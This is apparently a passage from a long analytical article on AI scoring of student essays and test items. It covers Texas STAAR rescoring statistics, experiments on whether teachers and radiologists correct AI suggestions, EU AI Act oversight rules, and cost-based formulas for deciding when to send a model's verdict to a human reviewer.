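By the end of July 2025, reviewers had changed about 28 per cent of the scores submitted for rescoring that year, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). In 2026 the rate fell to about 21 per cent. Districts that send in more tests probably include more whose scores are unlikely to change. The state had also begun to rescore some borderline essays automatically, which may have removed some of the strongest cases from the districts' requests.

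### Why the raised scores do not give an error rate

The computer gave 58 per cent of the scores that went up, but it scores about three quarters of the written answers, so human scores, at 42 per cent, were overrepresented. This does not show that humans were less accurate than the computer, because Texas sends them many of the hardest answers.

To find the success rates for computer and human scores, we would need to know how many requests concerned each. The table shows two hypothetical splits of the 64,489 requests, both consistent with about 7,700 raised computer scores and 5,600 raised human scores.

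| Requests about computer scores | Requests about human scores | Computer scores raised | Human scores raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 14,489 | 15% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 34,489 | 26% | 16% |

The human scores look much worse in the first case, and the computer scores look much worse in the second. Even the true split would describe only the answers people chose to contest. Districts usually send in tests that have a reasonable chance of improving, as an agency official pointed out to one superintendent.

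The agency also does not allow a rescore to lower a student's result, so the corrections never include scores that were too high. Ordinary disagreement between scorers therefore raises some scores even when the first scorer was as good as the second. In the agency's 2024 random sample, two human scorers gave different rubric scores to about a third of essays. If the second score is higher in half of those cases, rescoring would raise about one rubric score in six.

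Chief Justice Scott Brister made a similar point in July 2025, when he rejected a challenge by several districts that had objected to computer scoring. He wrote that a rescore can show whether the engine and a human agreed, but not necessarily which was right. This is a fair answer to a success rate of around 20 per cent, but a weaker one to the third-grade results in 2025, when scores rose on about 70 per cent of the tests submitted for rescoring across the state.

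In Dallas, scores rose on 85 per cent of about 450 third-grade tests. In nearly 40 per cent of cases the gain was at least four points on a ten-point scale, which is hard to explain as a difference in taste between scorers. Wrongly applied automatic zeros could explain such large gains, since about one in six grade 3 essays received an automatic zero in 2024. The agency could check this by counting how many of the raised scores had started as automatic zeros.

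The state's main reply is that few scores changed. More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026, and less than 0.5 per cent of all written answers received a new score, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). This figure shows how little the appeals altered the results, but it is not an error rate because it counts every unreviewed answer as correctly scored. If each request concerned a different test, reviewers looked at only about 2 per cent of the tests.

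Jake Kobersky, a spokesperson for the agency, said that scoring every essay by hand would take four to five times as many scorers, cost another $15 million to $20 million a year and delay the results. The extra cost is about $5 or $6 for each student who took a reading test. Hand scoring would remove the engine's faults, but not the disagreements between people. Since humans had given 42 per cent of the scores that went up in 2026, many families would still have reason to appeal.

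### Automatic rescoring near a performance level

In December 2025, Texas introduced automatic rescoring of essays for students whose raw score, the total points earned on the test, is within one point of the next performance level. The Texas Education Agency (2026) told districts that they could still submit other tests for rescoring.

Suppose a level starts at 30 points, the cutoffs for the other levels are far away, and three students have wrong scores on an essay worth ten points.

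| Student | Raw score | Essay score given | Essay score deserved | Correct raw score | Automatic rescore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 29 | 5 | 6 | 30 | Yes |
| Ben | 26 | 3 | 8 | 31 | No |
| Carla | 30 | 7 | 5 | 28 | No |

Ana's missing point is found, and she moves up a level. Ben also belongs in the higher level, but he lost five points, which leaves his raw score too low for the rule to apply. Carla keeps a level she did not earn, because the rule covers only students just below the line. Like the second reading on the California bar exam, the rule protects people from failing by mistake but slightly inflates the pass rate.

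The rule works less well as errors get larger. A student with a five-point error like Ben's loses the level if the correct total is from 30 to 34, which gives a recorded total of 25 to 29. Only students with a recorded 29 get a rescore. If equal numbers of students deserve each total, a rescore goes to all of those who lose the level through a one-point error, half of those who lose it through a two-point error, and one in five of those who lose it through a five-point error. A student whose essay received a zero instead of a six, as in Lowell, would have a one in six chance of a rescore.

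The second reading also can't correct errors in the short-answer scores, because it covers only the essay. A student with 29 points who wrongly lost one on a short answer stays below the cutoff if the essay score was right.

For the December 2025 tests, districts received a report with the original and new scores of every essay rescored through this process. Combined across the state, these reports would be more informative than the appeals because the rule selected essays without anyone having to complain. They would show how often a rescore changes the result for students just below a level, and the agency could break the figures down by who gave the original score. They would still provide little information about students further from the cutoff.

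### Who asks for a rescore

An appeal in Texas cost $50 in 2025, and the agency charged districts only if the score stayed the same. At the 2026 success rate, a family paying for its own appeal on those terms would have about a four-in-five chance of losing the $50. Ben Jones, the principal of Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas, thought parents at his school were unlikely to take that risk because most of the students come from low-income families.

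The district submitted 59 of the school's tests for rescoring, and 22 came back with higher scores. Seven students went from failing their English test to passing. Some of them no longer had to take remedial English, and one could stay in a class period for athletes. The new results arrived weeks after the school year ended, so these students spent part of the summer believing they had failed.

Dallas submitted 5,420 tests for rescoring in 2025, a quarter of all requests in a state with about 1,200 school districts and charter systems. Scores rose on 35 per cent of them, and the rest would have cost the district about $176,000 at the full fee. Alpine, a West Texas district of about 900 students, submitted 79 tests. About 29 scores rose, and the district was billed about $2,500 for the others.

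Districts have their own reasons to appeal, because test results affect the state's A to F ratings of schools and, in some places, teachers' pay. A district with a limited budget will gain the most from appealing tests where an extra point or two would lift a student to the next level. Students far below the line may have larger errors that nobody has a reason to look for, and students whose scores are too high have no reason to appeal.

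### Corrections that do not wait for an appeal

In late summer 2026, Texas corrected about twice as many results without any appeals. Content experts reviewed questions on which students type a number, a word or a short phrase, and about 27,200 students received extra credit, The Texas Tribune reported. This was 1.7 per cent of the more than 1.6 million exams in the review. Fixed rules about what counts as correct, rather than the essay engine, had scored these answers. The experts might, for example, accept "ferst" for "first".

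One such decision corrects the score of every student who typed the same answer, including those whose parents and schools would never have appealed. Nine schools and five districts also received higher ratings without having to request them.

Essays differ too much for one appeal to settle the scores of thousands of others, but a group of successful appeals can show where to look for more errors. In Massachusetts, doubts about three essays led to the discovery of about 1,400 wrong scores. The third-grade results from Dallas gave a much stronger reason to look further. Texas could have scorers reread a random sample of uncontested third-grade essays without seeing the original scores, free to lower scores as well as raise them. If many of those scores also rose by four points or more, the agency would know that the problem extended beyond the districts that had paid for a review.

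## What reviewers do with a model's suggested answer

Texas scorers never see the engine's score, but editors using AI Textbook Auditor and teachers using CHiLLER do see the model's answer. Routing a wrong answer to these people helps only if they change it. Few experiments in education have measured how often reviewers change wrong answers.

### A wrong mark of 5 out of 10

The largest of these studies, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), gave 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise had five answers, and the teachers had a list showing which were correct. About half of them saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and the rest saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2. The researchers randomly told each teacher either that the 5 came from a colleague or that it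 came from an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave the exercise a mark.

The table shows how far the teachers' marks were, on average, from the fair one.

| Error in the suggested mark | Said to come from a colleague | Said to come from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too generous (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

A teacher who counted the correct answers would be 0 points away from the correct mark, and one who kept the 5 would be 3 points away. If every teacher had done one or the other, 46 per cent would have kept the harsh mark when it came from a colleague and 53 per cent when it came from AI. Some probably raised the mark only part of the way, which the averages cannot show.

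According to the abstract, the AI label made the gap 22 per cent larger when the mark was harsh. That figure comes from a regression that adjusts for differences between the teachers; the unadjusted averages differ by 14 per cent. When the mark was generous, the label made no clear difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size. A combined analysis did find that the label's effect differed between harsh and generous marks.

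Much of the error remained under either label, even though the correct answers were listed on the page, and that matters more than the label itself. Generous errors remained more than harsh ones. Some teachers may dislike giving anyone 2 out of 10, so without a group that saw no suggested mark, we cannot tell how much of the gap the suggested 5 caused. The designs of two registered trials, *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* and *Teacher Biases and AI*, include such a group.

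The effect of the AI label did not vary significantly with years of teaching experience. It was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though the differences between groups are uncertain.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers kept harsh AI marks because they thought the AI was competent. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the human grader as more able whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking, so they may have been justifying their marks.

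### Teaching assistants who could reverse the model

Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, studied eleven teaching assistants who graded essays for an American economics course using a program built on GPT-4o. For each essay, the model judged about 35 rubric points, such as whether the student had said that almond milk and oat milk are substitutes in consumption. It also highlighted the relevant sentences and drafted comments. The assistants kept 88.7 per cent of its judgements and reversed the rest.

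An expert separately judged 60 essays, and the model matched her on 84.6 per cent of 2,100 rubric points. If she was right, the model gets about 15 in every 100 judgements wrong, but the assistants reversed only 11 in every 100. Even if every reversal fixed an error, more than a quarter of the errors remained. If three of the 11 reversals were mistakes, about ten in every 100 judgements were still wrong after review. These are rough estimates, because the expert and the assistants did not judge the same set of essays.

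Lu and colleagues also cite the 88.7 per cent as evidence that the model judges essays well, but this evidence is weak because the assistants could see the model's verdict on each essay before they agreed with it. Reversals fell from 4.7 per first draft on the first assignment to 0.7 on the second, which the researchers attribute to a clearer rubric. Less careful checking would have produced the same fall. Measuring the model's accuracy against the expert separately for each assignment would help show which explanation is right.

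The assistants spent about as long on each essay with the model as without it. Their students' revised drafts scored about 5 percentage points higher, but the same GPT-4o pipeline scored them, and a later human-graded test found no difference in learning.

In interviews, the assistants said the model tended to be too strict. They preferred this to leniency because they would recheck a point the model had marked as missing but might skip one it had marked as met. The Greek results are consistent with this, because reviewers there also left generous errors uncorrected more often than strict ones.

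Teachers in a small pilot described in *Implementation Considerations for Automated AI Grading of Student Work* (2025) also questioned the model's scores and did not treat them as final, but finding a model's errors is harder than acknowledging that it can make them.

### Why reviewers leave errors in place

Three mechanisms could explain these results. The clearest experiments on them come from law and medicine, so their numbers may not apply to marking.

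Anchoring occurs when a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences* (2006), Englich, Mussweiler and Strack gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them throw dice to set the sentence that the prosecutor was demanding. The researchers had loaded the dice to total 3 or 9. Participants who threw a 3 gave an average sentence of 5.3 months, and those who threw a 9 gave 7.8, even though they knew that the number meant nothing. A suggested mark looks far more relevant than a throw of dice, so a teacher who would have given an essay 8 may see a suggested 5, look for weaknesses that would explain it, and settle on 7.

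Over-reliance is different because the reviewer stops checking properly. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80 per cent of the X-rays correctly. When it was wrong, even the most experienced group classified only 45 per cent correctly, compared with 25 per cent for the middle group and 20 per cent for the least experienced.

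People also miss more errors when errors are rare, even with no suggestion to follow. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 X-rays in a session where half the cases had cancer, and they missed 12 per cent.

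The rarity of errors is less of a problem in a review queue, because routing concentrates errors there. In the publisher's invented example, eight of the 20 verdicts below the 0.70 threshold were wrong, and ten of the 80 accepted ones were. A specialist who checks an audit sample of accepted verdicts will see errors less often and may overlook a larger share of them, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. Raising the threshold also makes errors rarer in the queue, because most of the verdicts it adds are correct.

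A better model strengthens the last two mechanisms, because its errors are rarer and a reviewer who has agreed with it 200 times in a row has more reason to stop checking its answers.

### When the model's help improves marking

Seeing the model's answer can also help. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024) had ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones mark 50 English essays by Chinese high school students. The markers then saw a language model's score, confidence and explanation for each essay, and could change their marks. The table gives the average quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) with the essays' original scores.

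| Markers | Alone | After seeing the model's answer | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainees | 0.526 | 0.661 | 0.730 |
| Experienced teachers | 0.712 | 0.773 | 0.730 |

The trainees improved significantly, but the experienced teachers' gain could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The researchers conclude that the model raised trainees to expert level, because the difference between assisted trainees and unassisted experts was not statistically significant. With ten people in one group and five in the other, the test could easily miss a real difference.

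Some of the gain may have come from looking at the essays a second time, since all the markers saw the model's answer on their second look and no group took a second look without it. The developers had also trained the model on scores from the same exams, so the markers could see from its suggestions how the original scorers applied the rubric. The experienced teachers rated the system 4.4 out of 5 for efficiency, but Xiao and colleagues took this rating from a questionnaire, and the teachers had already marked every essay once.

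The trainees would have done better by copying the model's score every time. This pattern is common. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between options and in tasks where the AI alone was better than the people. Where the people were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both.

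Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 yes-or-no verdicts right, and a specialist working alone gets 80. She overrides the model 15 times, fixing five of its ten errors and spoiling ten correct verdicts. Together they get 85 right, which is better than she would do alone but worse than the model. Overrides improve on the model only if more than half of them are correct, so an override rate of 15 per cent doesn't by itself show that her review is helping.

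Lopes, Kubrusly and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Assessment Validity with Generative AI*, directly studied how teachers override a model's suggestions. Teachers at a Brazilian university used suggestions from a version of ChatGPT to classify medical exam questions by the kind of thinking they require, such as remembering a fact or analysing a case. The teachers followed the suggestions 75.2 per cent of the time. When they overrode a suggestion, they were right only 29.4 per cent of the time, which Lopes and colleagues see as human overconfidence.

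The evidence for that is thin. The 29.4 per cent matches the results for one teacher, who was right in five of 17 cases. Those cases came from questions on which the teacher's first answer had differed from the expert's, which made a low success rate almost inevitable. The model's score of 95 out of 100 on a separate test is less impressive than it sounds, because 81 of the questions belonged to one category. The model got all four "analyse" questions wrong, so a teacher would have been right to override it on those.

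Routing should make overrides more successful, since it sends people the cases where the model is weakest. On essays the model in the Chinese study scored with low confidence, experienced teachers who had seen its suggestions reached a QWK of 0.681 and trainees 0.568. The model reached 0.548, even after a slower second attempt with written reasoning. Both groups did worse than on ordinary essays, much as pairs of Texas scorers agreed less on low-confidence answers. The experienced teachers still improved substantially on the model, but the trainees barely did, so a school that relies on novices to review these cases may gain little.

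### Why a consistent bias does more damage than random error

Reviewers and models can also differ in how severely they mark. In 2026, Xiao, Patz and Wilson studied tests that combine human and machine scorers. (This is a different Xiao from the one behind the essay experiment.) Xiao (2026) reports in *New Publication* that systematic bias distorted the estimates of students' ability more than random inconsistency in the machine's scores did.

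Suppose one scorer is off by a full point on every answer, up or down at random, and another is always half a point too low. The table shows the typical error each would cause in a student's average score.

| Answers per student | Random scorer | Biased scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

The random scorer is worse on a single answer. Over many answers, its random errors largely cancel, shrinking with the square root of the number of answers, while the bias stays the same.

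The study used a family of statistical models that can estimate a scorer's severity and adjust for it. The basic version is

log(P*ₖ* / P*ₖ*₋₁) = student's proficiency − item's difficulty − scorer's severity − difficulty of step *k*

where P*ₖ* is the probability of getting a score of *k*. To separate a severe scorer from a weak group of students, the program needs answers that several scorers have marked, or other information that links the groups. Xiao reports that the estimates became much more stable as more scorers marked the same answers. In a real mathematics test with few such overlaps, the researchers stabilised the scale by tying the written questions to the multiple-choice ones, which need no scorer's judgement.

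Combining humans and machines helped most when their biases ran in opposite directions and cancelled out. Routing can prevent this, because the machine and the humans mark different answers. Suppose the machine is always half a point too low and humans are always half a point too high. Averaging their marks on the same answer would give the right score, but routing leaves each answer half a point off.

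| Student | Answers the machine scores | Answers humans score | Total received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 8 | 2 | 27 |
| Eli | 4 | 6 | 31 |

Eli gets four more points than Dana only because the machine's confidence was lower on his answers. If a human and the machine had both scored every answer, the average would have been 30 for each student. A testing program that routes answers should therefore use its random sample to measure how much the machine and humans differ in severity, and correct for that difference before adding up the scores.

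Showing the human the machine's score might narrow the gap between Dana and Eli through anchoring, but only by making the human scores depend on the machine's bias. The random sample would then no longer be a way to measure that bias.

### Comparing the remedies

Planted test cases have the most direct evidence of any method for checking whether reviewers catch errors. Without the 50 planted cancers, the hospital would not have known that its radiologists were missing 30 per cent of them. A publisher could do the same by adding items with known faults to the queue, each with a confident but wrong verdict from the model. It should include verdicts that are too harsh as well as too lenient, and remove all the planted items before anything goes into a test.

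If a reviewer misses 30 per cent of errors, ten planted cases have a 97 per cent chance of exposing at least one miss, but measuring her miss rate takes many more. If she catches 14 of 20, her true detection rate could plausibly be from 46 to 88 per cent, so it makes more sense to pool results across reviewers than to judge individuals on them. Adding ten planted cases to a queue of 100 that contains two real errors also raises the share of errors from 2 to 11 per cent. It is uncertain whether an increase of that size improves detection, because the hospital experiment compared ordinary screening with a session where half the cases had cancer.

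Blind review removes anchoring and over-reliance, since the reviewer has no suggestion to follow. The case for it is strong but indirect, because none of the marking experiments above compared blind and open review of the same answers. The reviewer also loses the model's good suggestions, which helped the Chinese trainees. Blind review need not take longer, as the American teaching assistants saved no time by seeing the model's judgements. One compromise is to have the reviewer record a mark, then show her the model's answer and let her change her mark. If the program saves both marks, it can later check whether her changes were improvements.

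Having a second reader mark everything doubles the work, but it catches some of the first reader's slips. If each independently misses 30 per cent of errors, together they will miss only 9 per cent, though two readers who share a bias will miss more. The second reader must not see the first one's mark. The Greek teachers who thought they were checking a colleague's work also left much of the error uncorrected.

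Limits on queue length have the weakest support. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) cites Klein's finding that marking many tests without a break makes grading less consistent. The judges in the Brazilian study complained of mental fatigue after classifying 200 questions, and the researchers cut the next set to 50. Neither result shows where the limit should be. A testing program could find its own limit by spreading planted cases through the day and checking whether reviewers miss more of them later.

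Warning reviewers that a model can make mistakes is easy, but it may do little by itself, because noticing that a system makes errors is only a first step towards correcting a particular one. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports an experiment outside education in which 93 per cent of people who had been told that the AI could make mistakes later said they had noticed some, compared with 82 per cent of those who had not been told.

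### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. In education, these include systems that evaluate what students have learned or decide who is admitted. A program that only checks test questions against a curriculum is probably not in this group, because it does not assess students.

Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for relying too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, schools and testing companies that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

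The Act does not require a person to check every mark, and Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors that overseers must catch. The Greek teachers had a list of the correct answers and full authority to change the 5, but on average they corrected only about half of the harsh error. The Act's oversight duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus amendments postpone them to 2 December 2027 for educational systems.

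## Setting a threshold from reviewer time and the cost of a missed error

The AI Act leaves schools and publishers to decide how much checking is enough. They can work this out from the probability that a decision is wrong, the time an expert takes to review it, and the harm a missed error would cause.

### The rule for a single decision

Let *p* be the probability that the model's decision is wrong, *L* the loss if an error gets through, and *c* the expert time a review takes. *L* and *c* need the same unit, so *L* can also be measured in minutes of the expert's time. If a publisher would spend an hour of a specialist's time to keep one item with the wrong skill statement out of a test, *L* is 60.

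Accepting the decision costs *pL* on average. Sending it to a specialist who never makes a mistake costs *c*. A review is therefore worthwhile when *pL* is greater than *c*, or

*p* > *c*/*L*

If a review takes 5 minutes, the cut-off is 5/60 = 0.083. With well-calibrated confidence scores, this means a confidence threshold of 0.917. C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) set out this rule for pattern-recognition programs that can decline to answer.

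A score can also be wrong by different amounts. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general version of Chow's rule that replaces *pL* with the expected loss. Suppose an engine gives an essay 3 points, and the right score is 3 with probability 0.7, 2 with probability 0.2 and 1 with probability 0.1. If each point of error counts as a loss of 20 minutes, the expected loss is 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 8 minutes. That is more than 5 minutes, so a human should read the essay.

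The rule needs accurate probabilities only near the cut-off. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a cut-off of 0.2. A program should then answer whenever it is more than 80 per cent sure, so the difference between 88 and 96 per cent does not affect the decision. A publisher with a threshold of 0.917 should therefore check calibration mainly on verdicts with confidence around 0.9.

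### When the reviewer makes mistakes

Suppose the specialist fixes a share *d* of the errors she sees and spoils a share *f* of the right decisions. A review then costs her time, plus the errors she leaves, plus the ones she creates:

*c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*fL*

This is less than *pL* when

*p* > (*c* + *fL*) / (*L*(*d* + *f*))

With *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05, the cut-off rises from 0.083 to 8/51 = 0.157, and the confidence threshold falls from 0.917 to 0.843. The values of *d* and *f* are assumptions, and the Greek teachers' results suggest that 0.8 may be too high for *d*.

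The table shows both versions applied to the publisher's 100 items, 18 of which had wrong verdicts. The totals are in minutes and include 60 for each error that remains.

| Threshold | Items reviewed | Total cost, perfect reviewer | Errors left, fallible reviewer | Total cost, fallible reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,080 | 18.0 | 1,080 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 830 | 14.3 | 905 |
| 0.70 | 20 | 700 | 12.2 | 832 |
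| 0.80 | 40 | 500 | 9.0 | 737 |
| 0.90 | 60 | 420 | 7.4 | 744 |
| Review everything | 100 | 500 | 7.7 | 962 |

The best of these thresholds is 0.90 for a perfect reviewer and 0.80 for a fallible one. The fallible reviewer would add more errors than she removed in the last 40 items, because only 5 per cent of those verdicts are wrong. Even if her time were free, the same would be true wherever *p* is below *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is 0.059 for her.

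Showing a reviewer the model's suggestion may change both speed and accuracy. In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Skill Tagging Speed but Degrades Accuracy* (2024), 22 people matched teaching material to skills in the US Common Core standards. Those who saw AI recommendations took about half as long. Their accuracy was 35 per cent lower, but the group was small and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

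The formula shows how much accuracy the publisher could give up for that speed. For a verdict with a 0.3 chance of being wrong, a five-minute review saves a net 7.3 minutes. If suggestions cut the review to 2.5 minutes and leave *f* unchanged, the saving is the same when *d* is 0.66, so suggestions are worthwhile on such verdicts if the reviewer still catches at least two thirds of the errors.

### Separate thresholds for separate verdicts

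*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. An item check has two classes, "match" and "mismatch". If a model is overconfident only in its "match" verdicts, raising the threshold for both wastes reviews on the "mismatch" verdicts.

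The losses may differ too. If an item wrongly accepted as a match loses the publisher 60 minutes and a sound item wrongly withdrawn loses it 20, the cut-offs for a perfect reviewer are 5/60 = 0.083 and 5/20 = 0.25. The publisher should then review "match" verdicts below 0.917 confidence and "mismatch" verdicts below 0.75.

Some grading systems choose a threshold without considering reviewer time or the harm from a missed error. Cong and colleagues describe one that maximises Youden's index, which here would be the share of errors sent to review minus the share of correct decisions sent to review. With calibrated scores, this amounts to reviewing every case whose chance of error is above the overall error rate. In the example, this method selects a threshold of 0.80 regardless of how serious a missed error would be.

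### An audit of 10,000 items

The Edmentum study's models gave no confidence scores, but a publisher can still apply the rule to the flagged items as a group. Suppose the publisher has 10,000 items and 5 per cent are labelled with the statement for a neighbouring skill. GPT-4o-mini checks every item, and a specialist reviews those it flags.

With the study's lenient prompt, the model was right on 85 per cent of sound grade 3 reading items and 56 per cent of neighbouring-skill mismatches. At those rates, it would wrongly flag 1,425 of the 9,500 sound items, correctly flag 280 of the 500 faulty ones and miss 220. The table also covers grade 2 mathematics and the strict prompt. The last column assumes the fallible specialist, with *d* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.05.

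| Items and prompt | Flagged | Rightly flagged | Faults missed by the model | Reviewer hours | Faults left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, lenient | 1,705 | 280 | 220 | 142 | 347 |
| Mathematics, lenient | 585 | 395 | 105 | 49 | 194 |
| Reading, strict | 3,900 | 385 | 115 | 325 | 368 |
| Mathematics, strict | 705 | 420 | 80 | 59 | 178 |

In mathematics, 68 per cent of the lenient prompt's flags are right, far above either cut-off, so the review is clearly worth doing. In reading, only 16.4 per cent are right, barely above the fallible reviewer's cut-off of 15.7 per cent. That reviewer fixes 224 faults but spoils 71 sound items, so 142 hours of work remove a net 153 faults. If only 4 per cent of the items were faulty before review, the review would not be worth doing.

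The strict prompt helps in mathematics, where it adds 120 reviews and finds 25 more faults, or about one for every five reviews. In reading, it takes 21 more reviews, or 105 minutes, to find each additional fault, which is too long if missing a fault wastes only 60 minutes. The strict prompt also leaves more faults in the reading bank than the lenient one does, because the specialist reviews so many sound items that she introduces more faults than the extra ones she fixes.

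Sending her all 10,000 items would be worse still. She would spend 833 hours fixing 400 faults and creating 475 new ones. A publisher in this position should first reduce *f*, for example by having a second specialist confirm each change.

### Why the benchmark's flags look more reliable

Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues report a precision of 0.93 for grade 3 reading. The odds form of Bayes' rule shows why the publisher's figure is so much lower:

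odds that a flagged item is faulty = odds before the check × (share of faults flagged / share of sound items flagged)

For neighbouring skills in reading, the ratio in brackets is 0.56/0.15 = 3.7. Three quarters of the study's pairs were mismatches, so the odds of a mismatch were 3 to 1 before the check. A flag raises them to 11.2 to 1, a probability of 92 per cent. In a bank with 5 per cent faults, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the same flag raises them to only 0.196 to 1, a probability of 16 per cent.

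The study's easier mismatches explain little of the difference. Even if the bank's faults were as easy to spot as the study's full mix of mismatches, the model would flag 74 per cent of them, and only 21 per cent of its flags would be right. The publisher therefore needs to estimate the bank's fault rate, which it can do from a random sample, before it can plan the reviewers' hours.

### How many accepted decisions to check

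The publisher needs an audit sample to estimate how many accepted decisions are wrong. If a share *q* of them is wrong, the chance that *n* random checks find no error is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For 300 checks, that chance is 5 per cent when *q* is 0.0099. A specialist who finds no errors in 300 checks can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent.

The checks would take 25 hours. The upper bound on the rate is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of clean checks, so halving the bound means doubling the sample. Showing that the rate is below 2 per cent takes 149 clean checks, compared with 598 for 0.5 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent.

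In the reading audit, 220 of the 8,295 unflagged items are faulty, so a sample of 300 would contain about eight faults. Finding eight would be consistent with a fault rate of about 1.2 to 5.2 per cent, or roughly 100 to 430 faults among the unflagged items. A sample of 1,200 would narrow the range to about 1.8 to 3.8 per cent but would take 100 hours to review.

These figures assume that the checker is always right. If she misses a fifth of the faults, finding none in a sample of 300 gives an upper bound of 1.2 per cent on the fault rate instead of 1 per cent. Wrongly rejecting sound items matters more, because if she does this to 5 per cent of them, she will report about 15 false faults and the estimated rate will be far too high. A second specialist should confirm every reported fault before anyone calculates the rate.

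### Faults confined to a small group

A random sample of all accepted items can easily miss a serious problem that affects few of them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 accepted items came from a company that the publisher recently bought, and 40 of them have the wrong skill statement. The overall fault rate is 0.4 per cent. A sample of 300 has a 30 per cent chance of including none of the 40, and if it includes only one, the error looks like an isolated slip.

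Ten checks within the group would have a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one fault, and would find four on average. Suppose the specialist finds four, then uses the other 290 checks on the remaining 9,900 items and finds one more. Weighting each result by the size of its group gives an estimate of 40 faults in the small group and 34 in the rest, or 0.74 per cent overall. Dividing five faults by 300 checks, without weighting, would give 1.7 per cent.

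Sampling within groups takes a lot of reviewer time when every group needs a tight bound. Edmentum's items fall into 12 combinations of grade and subject. Showing that the fault rate is below 1 per cent in each would take 299 checks per group with no faults found, or 299 hours across all 12 groups. A 5 per cent bound would take 59 such checks per group, or 59 hours in all. For live scoring, each day or batch should also count as a group, because a temporary fault like the one in Massachusetts may affect only some of them.

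### Learning to defer

The cost rule gives every case the same reviewer, with the same *d* and *f*. Learning to defer is a family of methods in which the system also predicts how well the expert will do on each case. In the basic version, described by Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, the case goes to the expert if she is at least as likely as the model to be right. Including the cost of her time, it should go to her when

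P(expert is right) − P(model is right) > *c*/*L*

The model might have a 0.55 chance of being right on one item and the specialist 0.60, perhaps because the skill statement is vague. On a second item, the chances are 0.75 and 0.98. Routing by low confidence would send her the first item before the second. But with *c*/*L* at 0.083, only the second is worth sending, because her review raises the chance of a right answer by 0.23 there and by only 0.05 on the first.

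To learn this rule, the system needs cases that have both a correct answer and the expert's answer. Training penalises it for the model's mistakes on cases it keeps and for the expert's mistakes on cases it refers. A publisher would therefore have to collect many blind reviews from each specialist and establish the correct answers separately.

Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, extend the rule to experts who can take only a fixed share of the cases. They prove that the best policy subtracts a "shadow price" from each expert's or model's expected accuracy and assigns the case to whichever has the highest result. The shadow price is just high enough to keep everyone's workload within capacity. With one model and one expert, the expert gets the cases where her expected accuracy most exceeds the model's.

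Suppose a specialist who makes no mistakes has 100 hours to review the lenient prompt's flags in both subjects of the 10,000-item audits, enough for 1,200 reviews at five minutes each. She should review all 585 mathematics flags first and then 615 of the reading flags. This would uncover about 496 faults, compared with about 354 if she divided her time in proportion to the number of flags in each subject. After those 100 hours, another five-minute review would prevent an average loss of 9.9 minutes, so five minutes of any other work she does should be worth at least that much.

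Wu and colleagues tested their method on pairs of models and, in one case, on an image classifier paired with a human annotator. It made fewer errors than random assignment at every capacity they tried. Random assignment is a weak baseline because a publisher would at least use the model's confidence, and the study did not compare the method with a plain confidence threshold. The system was also given the right answer after every case, whereas a publisher would have it only for the items an expert checked.

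### Experts who tire and queues that fill

An expert's accuracy can change during a working day. Mou and colleagues found nine people labelling simple photographs whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of a session, although all had passed the attention checks. Their system predicts an expert's current accuracy from the time elapsed and whether her recent answers were right.

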